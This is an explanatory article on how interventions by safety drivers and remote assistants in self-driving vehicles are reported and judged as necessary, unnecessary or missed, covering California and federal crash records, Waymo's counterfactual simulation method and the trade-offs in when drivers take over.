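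In comments on the draft, San Francisco's transport agency warned that companies might not count a vehicle as unable to continue while it waited for remote help, even if it waited 10, 20 or 30 minutes (SFMTA, 2025). The agency also asked the DMV to delete the word "active", because companies could decide for themselves whether a space such as the one in front of a fire station was an active lane. The adopted definition kept the word and set no time after which a waiting vehicle counts as immobilized.

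The agency had practical reasons for concern. Its letter describes five or six self-driving vehicles lined up near an overturned car with injured people inside, and waits of up to 90 minutes for a company's field crew. A crew's late arrival is a missed intervention if the harm to be prevented is a blocked road, and the reported wait time may be the only public sign of it.

### Hard braking and police notices

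Companies must now also report hard braking by the ADS on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, whether or not anyone intervened. The California DMV counts braking as hard if the vehicle decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The company must identify what the ADS was braking for, and one option is "no recognized object".

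In the earlier example of the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, an ADS that waited until the last moment and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would easily exceed this threshold. But if the speed limit on that street were 30 mph, the company would not have to report the stop. If the safety driver braked instead, the stop would not count as an ADS braking event on any road. SFMTA supported the reports but objected to the speed limit condition because virtually no roads in San Francisco meet it, even though the city has seen more automated driving than anywhere else in the state. It also pointed out that hard braking can reflect either excellent driving or risky driving that led to an emergency.

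Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a vehicle in automated mode break a traffic law. The company must normally pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. A notice could reveal a missed intervention like the one in Koopman's red light example, but only if an officer sees it, and the street in that example was empty.

### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) requires companies to report certain crashes nationwide. Under the June 2025 version, a company must report a crash involving an automated driving system (ADS) within five days if it is serious, for instance if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys or the vehicle hits a pedestrian. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, but only in more serious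 crashes. The California DMV requires a copy of the full report for every such crash in the state, and will keep applying the June 2025 requirements even if NHTSA rescinds the order.

A crash can be reportable if the ADS was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it was no longer driving when the crash happened. At 30 mph, a vehicle covers about 400 metres in that time. Without this rule, companies could leave out crashes in which a safety driver took over too late, for example by braking a quarter of a second too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

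NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo (PE24016) in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo vehicles hitting objects such as gates, chains and parked cars, or apparently disobeying traffic controls. In some cases with a test driver aboard, the automated driving system (ADS) had disengaged moments before the incident. A record limited to crashes with the ADS engaged at impact would have omitted any such collision, even though the ADS had driven the vehicle into the situation. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after Waymo had recalled vehicles to update their software.

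The 30-second rule requires a crash to be recorded but does not establish who was at fault. The same list can therefore include a crash in which the driver took over too late and one in which the driver caused a collision that the ADS would have avoided, as Waymo claimed of its test driver in Mountain View. It can also include a driver who took over at the end of a test route and crashed 25 seconds later through ordinary carelessness.

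Telling necessary, unnecessary and missed interventions apart requires the narrative, a short account of the crash that the company writes for each report. The company can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was built for. Tesla asked for this with the narratives of its early robotaxi crashes, so the public could see that a crash had happened but not what the person monitoring the car had done. Even an unredacted narrative is the company's own account, and checking it requires the vehicle's data. California requires companies to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision for three years, which can be very useful for investigating a single case.

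### What each record captures

The table below compares these records. "Partly" means a record includes some interventions of that kind. None of the records has a field for whether an intervention was necessary, so readers have to work that out themselves.

| Record | Necessary interventions | Unnecessary interventions | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's annual disengagement reports (last year: to November 2025) | Partly: takeovers that the company judged safety to require, but not remote advice | Partly: precautionary takeovers, if the company chose to include them | Partly: takeovers that came too late, but not failures to act |
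| California's monthly system failure reports | Partly: takeovers by test drivers after a malfunction, and perhaps after a bad decision | Partly: takeovers after a malfunction that would have caused no harm | Partly: late takeovers after a malfunction |
| California's immobilization reports | Partly: retrieval and driving by a person, but not remote advice | Absent | Partly: long waits before a person moved the vehicle |
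| California's braking reports | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| California's police notices | Absent | Absent | Partly: traffic violations that an officer saw and a test driver could have prevented |
| Federal crash reports under the SGO | Partly: only if a reportable crash still followed | Partly: only if a reportable crash followed | Partly: only if a reportable crash followed |

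## How to estimate what would have happened without the intervention

Judging whether an intervention was necessary requires estimating what would have happened without it. Engineers usually do this with counterfactual simulation, which models the seconds after the takeover as if the ADS had kept driving.

### Replay and simulation

The vehicle's recording is the natural place to start, but after the takeover it shows a person driving. Suppose a test vehicle approaches the back of a traffic jam too fast, and the safety driver brakes and stops it. The recording shows the vehicle stopping safely, but not whether the ADS would have stopped it.

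The blog post *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), from Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, uses this case to compare two methods. In open-loop replay, engineers play back the recording and run its sensor data through the driving software again. They can see why the driver braked and check whether the software detected the stopped cars, but not where the software's driving decisions would have led, because the vehicle in the replay follows the recorded path regardless of them.

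In closed-loop simulation, which the company calls re-simulation, the software controls the simulated vehicle, and each decision starts from where the previous one left the vehicle. If the software brakes too late, the simulated vehicle hits the jam. Engineers still take the other cars' movements from the recording, but they have to recalculate their positions relative to the simulated vehicle. If the simulated vehicle has travelled 8 metres further than the real one, a stopped car 20 metres ahead of the real vehicle is 12 metres ahead of the simulated vehicle.

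Recalculating positions can't add anything the sensors didn't detect. If the real vehicle stopped behind a parked van and the simulated one drives past it, the recording may not show what was on the other side of the van.

The behavior of other road users is harder to estimate, because they reacted to what the person who intervened did. *Vehicle Disengagement Simulation and Evaluation* (Lu, Qureshi and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from the self-driving company Woven Planet, gives the example of a safety driver who takes over and changes lanes, causing a car in the new lane to slow down. If the ADS had driven straight on, that car would have kept its speed, so a simulation that copies its recorded braking puts it in the wrong place. An expert who reviews recordings to judge whether an intervention was needed, as in the Munich study, has to allow for the same effect by eye.

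### Waymo's method

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the seven-step method Waymo used to simulate takeovers by its safety drivers in the Phoenix area. Its authors all worked for Waymo.

1. Engineers take the vehicle's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data.
2. They load the version of the software that the vehicle was running at the time.
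3. The software drives the simulated vehicle for a few seconds beyond the takeover.
4. A first check compares the simulated vehicle's path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If they never overlap, the simulation has found no contact.
5. If they do overlap, the engineers discard the other road user's recorded path from the takeover onwards. They replace it with one from a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
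6. A second check compares the new paths. The case counts as a simulated contact only if they still overlap.
7. The engineers estimate how severe the contact would have been from the type of object or road user involved, the impact speed and the angle.

Schwall and colleagues explain the need for the fifth step with an invented example. A Waymo vehicle with a car behind it detects a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing and begins to slow. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the car behind never has to slow down.

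In the simulation, the ADS keeps slowing the vehicle, but the car behind stays at its recorded speed and hits it. The first check therefore finds a collision that almost any attentive driver would have avoided by braking. In the fifth step, the engineers let the simulated follower respond to the slowing vehicle, which is the stimulus. After a delay, the follower brakes or swerves, within the limits of what a person and a car can do.

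Waymo built these models from research on how drivers behave, and calibrated them on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. In the models, a person begins to react when something unexpected happens, such as the car ahead braking. Waymo uses different models for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. For the published results, each model produced a single response to a given situation, although Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that real people's reaction times vary with their ability and where they are looking.

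The engineers model reactions only after they find an overlap, so they can rule out an apparent collision but can't detect one that the recorded paths conceal. Suppose a safety driver brakes and sounds the horn, and a pedestrian who was walking into the road jumps back. The simulation replays the jump, so the simulated vehicle passes without contact and the takeover looks unnecessary, even though the pedestrian might have kept walking without the horn.

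### What Waymo found in 2019

In 2019, Waymo's vehicles drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers aboard. Schwall and colleagues also include 65,000 driverless miles, up to September 2020. Over all these miles, the vehicles had 20 actual contacts with other road users. There were another 27 contacts in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over.

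Two of the 20 actual contacts happened after the safety driver had taken over. According to the simulations, both would have been moderately worse if the ADS had kept driving, so the drivers seem to have made the contacts less severe. Schwall and colleagues therefore count both by their simulated outcomes, which gives published totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

Waymo graded each contact from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse.

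| Estimated severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag deployed or expected to | 1 | 8 |
| S1, an airbag deployed or expected to in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |

The simulated contacts were more serious overall, with 13 of the 29 reaching S1, compared with 4 of the 18 actual contacts. If the simulations are roughly right, the safety drivers prevented most of the worst collisions these vehicles would have had.

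The simulations found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Since the 27 cases with simulated contact made up less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Schwall and colleagues count every end of automated mode, whatever the reason, and only a tiny fraction were related to safety, so the 99.9% figure does not show how often Waymo's drivers were needlessly cautious.

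The share of takeovers found to have prevented a contact depends heavily on which takeovers are counted. Google, where Waymo began, simulated takeovers for its first disengagement report in California. According to Fortune (2016), its test drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons in the reporting period, and the simulator showed that 13 of these takeovers had prevented contact with another object. That is 19%, compared with less than 0.1% for Waymo in Phoenix. The difference is very weak evidence about the drivers or the software, because Waymo's total of 27,000 or more includes routine takeovers and Google's 69 does not.

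Whether a takeover counts as necessary can depend on an assumption about another driver, as it did in one of Waymo's simulated contacts. Late at night, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo vehicle's lane. In the simulation without the takeover, the ADS detected the car, braked fully and stopped, and the car hit the stationary vehicle at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. That is plausible, but if Waymo had assumed that the driver would swerve away at the last moment, the takeover would not have counted as preventing a collision.

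The same case also shows that an intervention can be necessary even when the ADS breaks no rule. The simulated vehicle had stopped in its own lane, but the ADS still did worse than the safety driver. The other car follows its recorded path in the simulation, and on that path it missed the real vehicle, so the safety driver must have moved out of its way.

### How a reaction time can decide the verdict

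Waymo's example of the slowing vehicle contains no numbers, so the ones here are invented. The test vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, with 20 metres between them. The ADS starts to brake for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver takes over almost at once and keeps going without incident.

The speed and the gap are realistic. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reconstructed real crashes in China and found that the rear car was typically travelling at 9 to 16.5 metres a second, with a gap of 13.5 to 32.5 metres. The braking in this example is harder than that of the front cars in those crashes.

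In the simulation, the ADS brakes at 5 metres per second squared until it stops, 18 metres further on. If the follower keeps its recorded speed, it reaches the vehicle after 2.8 seconds and hits it at 30 mph. The engineers therefore replace the recorded path with a modelled reaction, and assume that the follower brakes as hard as the ADS does. Both cars then need the same distance to brake, so the gap shrinks only by the distance that the follower covers before braking:

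remaining gap = 20 − 13.4 × reaction time

With a reaction time of 1.0 second, the follower stops 6.6 metres behind the vehicle, so the takeover was unnecessary. With 2.0 seconds, the follower needs 6.8 metres more than it has and hits the vehicle at about 18 mph, so the takeover was necessary, at least if the harm in question is a collision. The answer changes at a reaction time of 20 ÷ 13.4, or about 1.5 seconds.

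The ADS and the safety driver do exactly the same things in both versions. Whether the takeover was necessary depends entirely on how quickly a third person would have reacted. That person never had to react, so nobody measured their reaction time.

### From yes or no to a probability

Nobody knows how quickly that driver would have reacted, so considering a range of reaction times makes more sense. The shares in this table are also invented.

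| Follower's reaction time | Share of drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 50% | Stops 6.6 metres short |
| 1.3 seconds | 30% | Stops 2.6 metres short |
| 1.6 seconds | 15% | Hits the vehicle at about 8 mph |
| 2.0 seconds | 5% | Hits the vehicle at about 18 mph |

Without the takeover, the chance of a rear-end collision is 15% plus 5%, or 20%. The takeover still counts as unnecessary because a collision probably wouldn't have followed, but the risk was far from zero. If the gap were 15 metres instead of 20, only the drivers who react in 1.0 second would stop in time, and the chance of a collision would rise to 50%.

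Probabilities matter even more when a company adds up many cases. Over 100 takeovers like this one, a model that always assumes a reaction time of 1.0 second predicts no collisions, and one that always assumes 2.0 seconds predicts 100. Using the range of reaction times in the table gives 20 collisions. Assuming a single reaction time can bias the total no matter how many takeovers the company simulates. Schwall and colleagues mention that using probabilities could improve their method but would make it more complex.

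*Safety Measurement for a Counterfactual Risk in Autonomous Vehicle Driving* (Tien, Freeman and colleagues, 2023), a patent application, proposes scoring takeovers with a statistical model that estimates the probability of a collision. The model learns from past stretches of driving, each labelled 1 if something dangerous happened and 0 if it didn't. Its inputs are measurements such as speed, distance and the deceleration needed to avoid a collision. It can then give a probability for each part of the drive that would have happened without the takeover, and combine these into a score.

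During training, the penalty for each stretch of driving is −(y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)), where y is the label and p is the predicted probability. If something dangerous did happen, the penalty is about 0.1 for a prediction of 90% and about 2.3 for a prediction of 10%, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty.

There are two reasons to read such a score with care. In the application, "collision" includes near misses, so a score of 20% would not mean a 20% chance of hitting something. The training data may also include dangerous events that a takeover prevented. Nobody observed these events, so the model would learn partly from other estimates.

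Lu and colleagues propose running two simulations. In the first, other road users move as they did in the recording, and in the second, they move as the software predicts. A weighted combination of the two gives a score for how appropriate the takeover was. They suggest giving the recorded movements more weight because they really happened, although the recording can mislead when road users were reacting to the safety driver.

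They can also reduce that problem by having the software use the first second or two after a takeover to predict the next ten. Other people have rarely had time to respond to the safety driver by then, so the prediction draws on recent evidence that the takeover has barely affected.

Lu and colleagues simulate the path that the ADS had planned before the takeover. But an ADS continually revises its plan, so the simulation could show a crash even if the ADS was about to brake. Waymo avoids this problem by running the ADS software in simulation.

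The word "appropriate" is also misleading, because a takeover can be unnecessary and still seem reasonable. In one of their examples, another car drifts partly over the lane line and the safety driver takes over. The simulation shows that the other car would not have come any further, and the driver receives a message that the takeover was inappropriate.

Neither patent application shows that the company used its method or that the scores were accurate.

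### What simulations leave out

These simulations cover only a few seconds, which is long enough to find out whether the ADS would have braked for a pedestrian, but far too short to show how a robotaxi stuck behind a parked van would have fared without help. Schwall and colleagues note that people's behaviour is much harder to model over long periods than in the moments around a possible collision. The method therefore works much better for evaluating takeovers by safety drivers than advice from remote assistants.

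In its published figures, Waymo also counts only contact as harm. It looks for near misses in its simulations too, but the 27 don't include takeovers that prevented only a near miss, as in Koopman's one-inch example. The published totals do, however, include three cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist touched the side of a stationary vehicle at low speed, which few people would call dangerous.

It would help to grade near misses, as Zhou does by sorting simulated encounters by their shortest time to collision. Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. Zero is a crash, anything up to 0.5 seconds is a near-crash, and two further grades extend to 1 and 2 seconds. A vehicle that is 5 metres from a stopped car and still closing at 13.4 metres a second has 0.37 seconds left, so the encounter is a near-crash even if the vehicle swerves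 and avoids a collision.

The severity grades assume a single impact, so if a collision would have pushed a car into oncoming traffic, the second impact doesn't count. Schwall and colleagues argue that this rarely matters. In 99% of police-reported crashes between vehicles on comparable roads, and in 95% of the fatal ones, there was no second impact or one no worse than the first.

To find out whether a takeover was necessary, engineers have to simulate the software version that was driving at the time, whereas they simulate a newer version to check whether they have fixed a problem. Schwall and colleagues used the old versions because Waymo's engineers had improved the newer software by studying the same takeovers. If a company reports only that its vehicle "would have coped", it may be describing software that the vehicle wasn't running at the time.

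### Checking a company's verdict

Nobody can check a counterfactual simulation against what really happened, because the takeover changed the drive. Engineers can only test parts of it. Applied Intuition suggests simulating stretches of a drive without a takeover and confirming that the simulated vehicle stays close to the real one's path. It also warns that if the computer running the simulation is too slow, the driving software may react late and give a different result on each run. An engineer could then wrongly conclude that the vehicle would have been dangerous without the takeover.

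This test shows whether the simulation reproduces the behaviour of the ADS, but not whether the simulated people react realistically, because on those stretches they can follow their recorded paths. In the invented case, a simulation could pass the test perfectly and still give the follower the wrong reaction time.

Waymo's models of human reactions and its driving software are proprietary. This is a general problem. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023) write in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* that manufacturers carry out most safety assessments themselves, with little or no outside evaluation. The team came from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which has an interest in assessing these risks independently.

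Zanardi and colleagues take ordinary drives rather than takeovers and simulate each one again, making the other road users behave worse and worse, for example by reacting more slowly, looking away for longer or being more likely to ignore a stop sign. The "counterfactual safety margin" is the smallest amount of misbehaviour that makes a collision more than negligibly likely. In the invented case, that point comes at a reaction time of about 1.5 seconds. The team also tested a deliberately worsened driving program, which had a smaller margin, as expected.

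Outsiders who don't have the company's software can run the simulation without the intervention twice, once with a vehicle that doesn't react at all and once with a vehicle that reacts as well as possible. The true margin should lie between the two results.

The same approach can show whether some takeovers prevented a collision. If the pedestrian in the 30 mph example never left the pavement, even a vehicle that drove straight on would have missed them, so the takeover prevented no collision. If the pedestrian stepped out 40 metres ahead, an unresponsive vehicle would have hit them after three seconds, while an ideal one would have stopped with 27 metres to spare. An outsider can't tell which of these the real vehicle would have resembled without evidence from the company.

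Even the first verdict isn't fully certain, because an ADS can make a situation more dangerous than if it had done nothing, as when the Munich van began to accelerate towards a bus. To be confident that a takeover was unnecessary, an outsider would also have to rule out that the ADS would have steered or accelerated into danger.

### Newer methods

Some newer simulators use driving world models, AI models that generate video of what a vehicle's cameras would see next. Developers have presented several as able to show what would have happened if a vehicle had driven differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that these models usually predict something else.

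Suppose a test vehicle approaches a junction, the safety driver brakes, and a car then pulls out of a side street. To judge the takeover, engineers need to know what would have happened if the driver had not braked and the car had still pulled out. But a world model normally receives only the vehicle's alternative path and the video up to the takeover. The video doesn't show that a car is about to appear, so the model may generate a convincing drive past an empty side street. Engineers who relied on that result could wrongly classify the intervention as unnecessary.

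Let H be the video up to the takeover, F the recording after it, a the alternative path and Y the outcome. The usual method estimates p(Y | H, a), the probability of the outcome given the history and the alternative path. Judging the takeover requires p(Yₐ | H, F), the probability of the outcome that the alternative path would have had on the recorded occasion. Zhang and colleagues estimate this with a method from the theory of causation, which first uses the whole recording to work out what the world was like, then changes the vehicle's path, and then predicts what follows.

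Real driving doesn't provide a correct answer to test against, so Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator that can rerun a scene with one thing changed. They built 186 cases in which another car emerged from a side street, cut in or braked ahead. They ran each case three times: first as originally driven, then with the vehicle on a different path, and then on that different path without the event. They scored each model's video on a scale from 0, if it matched the third run, to 1, if it matched the second.

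The two models Zhang and colleagues tested, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged 0.38 and 0.31, so their videos were closer to a world in which the event never happened. The researchers then copied what the real recording showed into the new camera view and had the models fill in only the rest. This raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining.

This is good evidence that a simulation should use the recording from after the takeover as well as before it. It doesn't show that simulated people react realistically, because each test covered only one second and the other cars followed fixed scripts. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because people need about a second to react. But in the invented case, the outcome depends on what the follower does after that first second.

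Zhou's simulations also use a fixed path for the other car, but they have a better reason to. They test Apollo, Baidu's driving software, as it approaches a slower car from behind, and drivers seldom react to what is behind them. A fixed path would fail in Waymo's example, where the outcome depends on how the person following reacts.

Other researchers use such reconstructions to improve the software. *DRARL* (2025) uses takeovers from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou to test whether a method can recognise "casual" takeovers, which had no underlying reason, so that developers don't retrain the software unnecessarily. In *XMind* (2026), a vehicle stores the simulated results of several possible actions and consults them when it meets a similar danger later.

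*XMind* also cites work by Nishiyama and colleagues, who use counterfactual simulation to separate planning failures that a vehicle could have avoided from those it couldn't. Sometimes the takeover itself shows that a failure was avoidable. For example, Waymo's safety driver escaped the car coming the wrong way, which showed that stopping in the lane was not the only option.

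## Why unnecessary interventions happen and what they cost

Engineers can take days to simulate a takeover, but the safety driver has a second or two to decide whether to take over, before anyone knows what the ADS will do. In the example of the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, a driver who waited to see whether the vehicle would brake could react too late. Before it brakes, a vehicle that will brake late looks just like one that won't brake at all, so a careful driver will sometimes take over from a vehicle that would have stopped.

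### When it makes sense to take over

How readily a driver should take over depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the driver does nothing, N the cost of an unnecessary takeover and M the cost of a missed one. A driver who takes over does so needlessly with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p)N. A driver who does nothing faces an expected cost of pM. Taking over is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)N, which is the same as

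p > N / (N + M)

If a missed intervention does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, a driver should take over once the chance that a takeover is needed exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Of 1,000 takeovers at that threshold, about 999 will be unnecessary, but the driver will have been right to make them all. Even when the chance is 10%, a hundred times the threshold, nine in ten takeovers will be unnecessary. In Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. That total includes routine disengagements, but even if they were excluded, a very high share would not show that Waymo's drivers were too cautious.

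The ratio of 1,000 is invented, and no driver calculates this while driving. The right ratio would be much higher when the risk is killing a pedestrian than when it is scraping a bumper. The rule also assumes that a takeover always prevents the harm. If it did so only half the time, the threshold would roughly double.

To see how the two mistakes trade off, suppose a safety driver meets 11,110 worrying moments over a long period of testing. The chance of harm is 0.01% in 10,000 of them, 0.5% in 1,000, 5% in 100 and 50% in the last 10. Without any takeovers, harm would follow 16 times on average. The table gives the average results for a driver who judges these chances correctly, with losses expressed as an equivalent number of unnecessary takeovers.

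| The driver takes over when the chance of harm is at least | Takeovers | Unnecessary takeovers | Missed interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 11,005 |
| 5% | 110 | 100 | 6 | 6,100 |
| 0.5% | 1,110 | 1,095 | 1 | 2,095 |
| 0.01% | 11,110 | 11,094 | 0 | 11,094 |

The third driver follows the threshold rule and has the lowest total cost, although almost 99% of that driver's takeovers are unnecessary. If any of these drivers became more cautious, they would miss fewer necessary interventions but make more unnecessary ones, and becoming less cautious would have the opposite effect. Reducing both mistakes requires a vehicle that drives better or a driver who is better at distinguishing dangerous moments from harmless ones.

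### What drivers are reacting to

Some unnecessary takeovers result from company instructions. According to Templeton's 2022 post on 4brad, companies tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any concern about safety, and the concern often turns out to be misplaced. This very low threshold for taking over is sensible if missing a necessary intervention could cause serious harm.

The best evidence on drivers' reasons for intervening comes from driver assistance, where the person remains the driver throughout. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent test cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting in Germany. The cars controlled their own speed, using maps, road signs and the distance to the car ahead, while the drivers steered. After each intervention, the driver recorded a spoken explanation. The final data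 cover 17 drivers, 4,334 km and 3,335 interventions, or one intervention every 1.7 minutes.

With each driver given equal weight, 53.7% of interventions were made out of personal preference, such as wanting to take a roundabout faster. Another 27.7% were for traffic situations that the system wasn't built to handle, such as red lights, and 12.3% corrected wrong information from the sensors or the map. The rest included accidental interventions. Almost all of the preference interventions would count as unnecessary if the only harm considered is a collision, and many of them raised the car's speed above the legal limit.

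Safety drivers testing an ADS don't have the same freedom to adjust the car to their preferences, so these shares won't apply to test fleets. But the study shows the value of asking drivers at the time why they intervened. Seegert and colleagues had to infer the reasons for the six unnecessary interventions in Munich, and they recommend driver debriefs or short notes at each disengagement.

A larger and more recent study uses measurements instead of explanations. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. They examined whether drivers take over when the car approaches the vehicle ahead in a way that a person would not.

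Wang and Zhou's measure is "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap. A car that is 25 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a looming value of 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 per second. They first fitted a model to the way people braked after takeovers. They then used the model to simulate one second of human driving from the car's actual position in the seconds before a takeover. If the real car ended up with more looming than the simulated driver, it was braking too little or too late by human standards.

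In the main analysis, 308 of 1,887 approaches ended in disengagement. Each additional 0.01 per second of looming beyond the model's prediction was associated with about 20% higher odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second. This association doesn't establish cause, and including the excess looming improved the prediction of disengagements only slightly. Still, it fits the idea that drivers compare the car's braking with how they would brake themselves. If so, an ADS that brakes later than a person would, but hard enough to stop, may prompt takeovers without being dangerous.

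A takeover can be necessary even when the driver acted out of discomfort. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, from the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, attributes more than 80% of disengagements to drivers who felt uncomfortable or acted as a precaution because they lacked confidence. But it also attributes about 75% to errors in perception, localisation or control. If both figures refer to the same disengagements, at least 55% involved both an uneasy driver and an error, so many of these drivers were reacting to a real fault. Such a fault can be harmless, but it gave them a better reason to take over than discomfort alone.

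### What is lost when the driver takes over

An unnecessary takeover ends the test before engineers can see how the ADS would have handled the situation, so they have to rely on simulation. A driver who always brakes for stopped cars also never sees the ADS stop for one, so they never get a good reason to wait a little longer next time.

Unnecessary takeovers also raise the disengagement count even when driving is no more dangerous. Koopman points out on Safe Autonomy that better training, or a stricter policy on when to take over, can raise the count while making testing safer. The count also depends on who is driving. In the commuter study, six of the 17 drivers made over 80% of the interventions that delayed braking for a lower speed limit. Assigning such drivers to a different car could change that car's count considerably, even if its software stayed the same.

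Vague descriptions of disengagements can make it impossible to correct for unnecessary ones afterwards. The law firm Fenwick (2020) found that Toyota Research Institute had described almost all of its California disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement". Several companies used "perception discrepancy", which could cover anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction.

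Unnecessary interventions can also annoy drivers, though this matters much less than the possibility that the takeover itself leads to a crash. All 17 commuters agreed that needing fewer interventions would make them more satisfied, and those who intervened more often per minute tended to be less satisfied. But their low satisfaction may have led them to intervene more.

### Crashes after a safety driver takes over

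A takeover can cause a crash if the driver brakes or steers in a way the ADS would not have and another road user can't respond in time. This may have happened in Mountain View, where the Waymo test driver moved into the path of a motorcyclist.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* covers older cases from California, between 2015 and 2019. It examines 168 crashes of vehicles that had been driving themselves, and 41 of these crashes involved a disengagement. It classes 19 of the disengagements as precautions and 16 as reactions to a reckless road user. Three followed an unwanted movement by the vehicle, two were planned and one was an operator error. In 21 of the 41 cases, the event right after the disengagement was another road user hitting the test vehicle, and in seven it was the test vehicle hitting another road user or an object.

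The study's figure of 68% for disengagements followed immediately by a collision comes from these 28 cases. The sample included only crashes, so the figure doesn't measure the risk of taking over, and the 19 precautionary cases are not evidence that precautionary takeovers are especially dangerous.

Estimating the risk requires starting from all disengagements. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* cites two earlier analyses that did this with California's reports. Banerjee and colleagues found that 0.8% of disengagements in the 2014–2016 data led to a crash, and Favarò and colleagues found about 0.6%, or one in 178, for 2014–2017. In Waymo's Phoenix data, two contacts followed a takeover among more than 27,000 disengagements, a rate of less than one in 13,500. That total includes routine takeovers, which the California reports were supposed to leave out, so the lower rate doesn't show that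 Waymo's drivers took over more safely.

These rates don't measure how many crashes the takeovers caused, because safety drivers take over in situations that are already more dangerous than average, and some of the crashes would have happened anyway. In Waymo's simulations, both Phoenix contacts would have been worse if the driver had not taken over.

Wang and Zhou's measurements show why danger often continues after a takeover, even when the driver responds well. They looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

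Some of this is unavoidable. A car 25 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of 5 seconds. That time keeps falling until the car slows by more than 1 metre per second squared relative to the one ahead (the closing speed squared divided by the gap). A driver who has only just touched the brake may not be slowing that much yet. So Wang and Zhou's result doesn't mean that the takeovers made things worse, and the gap might have shrunk further without them. But if the assistance was about to brake firmly, a driver who took over and braked gently at first could lose time.

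The threshold rule can include this risk in N, the harm from an unnecessary takeover. Suppose that one unnecessary takeover in 1,000 causes a crash as bad as a miss. That adds 1 to N, doubling it, and raises the threshold from about 0.1% to 0.2%. If one in 100 did so, the threshold would be about 1.1%. Drivers should therefore be less ready to take over where a sudden manoeuvre is dangerous, for instance with a lorry close behind. Even then, a 2% chance of hitting a pedestrian would justify taking over.

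### Koopman's objection to rewarding low counts

Companies that have to publish their disengagements have a reason to avoid takeovers, even harmless ones. Koopman argues on Safe Autonomy that journalists will rank companies by these numbers and that a company's next round of funding may depend on them. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will look worse than one that tells them to wait a little longer. The pressure to wait mainly affects borderline cases, where people can persuade themselves that waiting is probably safe.

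The invented figures from earlier show how much this could matter. Suppose each reported takeover does nine times as much damage to the company's reputation as an unnecessary takeover does in itself, and the driver takes this into account. The threshold for taking over would rise from about 0.1% to about 1%, so the driver in the table would stop taking over at the 1,000 moments with a 0.5% chance of harm. Unnecessary takeovers would fall from 1,095 to 100, which would look like great progress, but missed interventions would rise from one to six.

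Koopman also thinks the counts discourage difficult testing, because a company could improve its figures by circling an empty block at four in the morning. Fenwick makes a similar point about tests that are safe and useful but need many disengagements. In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, Templeton had already called for an end to the reports. He argued that they pushed companies to do things that might be unsafe, and that the state should measure the safety of testing instead of the quality of prototypes.

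The argument about the incentive is convincing, but there is little evidence of how companies responded to it. Koopman's examples are hypothetical, and he says he isn't accusing companies of doing this deliberately. Companies also have strong reasons to avoid crashes. Templeton notes on 4brad that Pony.ai lost its permit after a minor single-car crash. However, a driver who doesn't take over in a borderline case will usually avoid a crash anyway, whereas every reported takeover adds to the count.

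California's switch to monthly failure reports should put less pressure on drivers, because purely precautionary takeovers no longer count. But the reports also leave out malfunctions after which the driver did nothing, so a company that wants a short report still has some reason to prefer drivers who wait to take over. Requiring companies to report every malfunction, whatever the driver did, would be better.

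### Why companies should still track unnecessary takeovers

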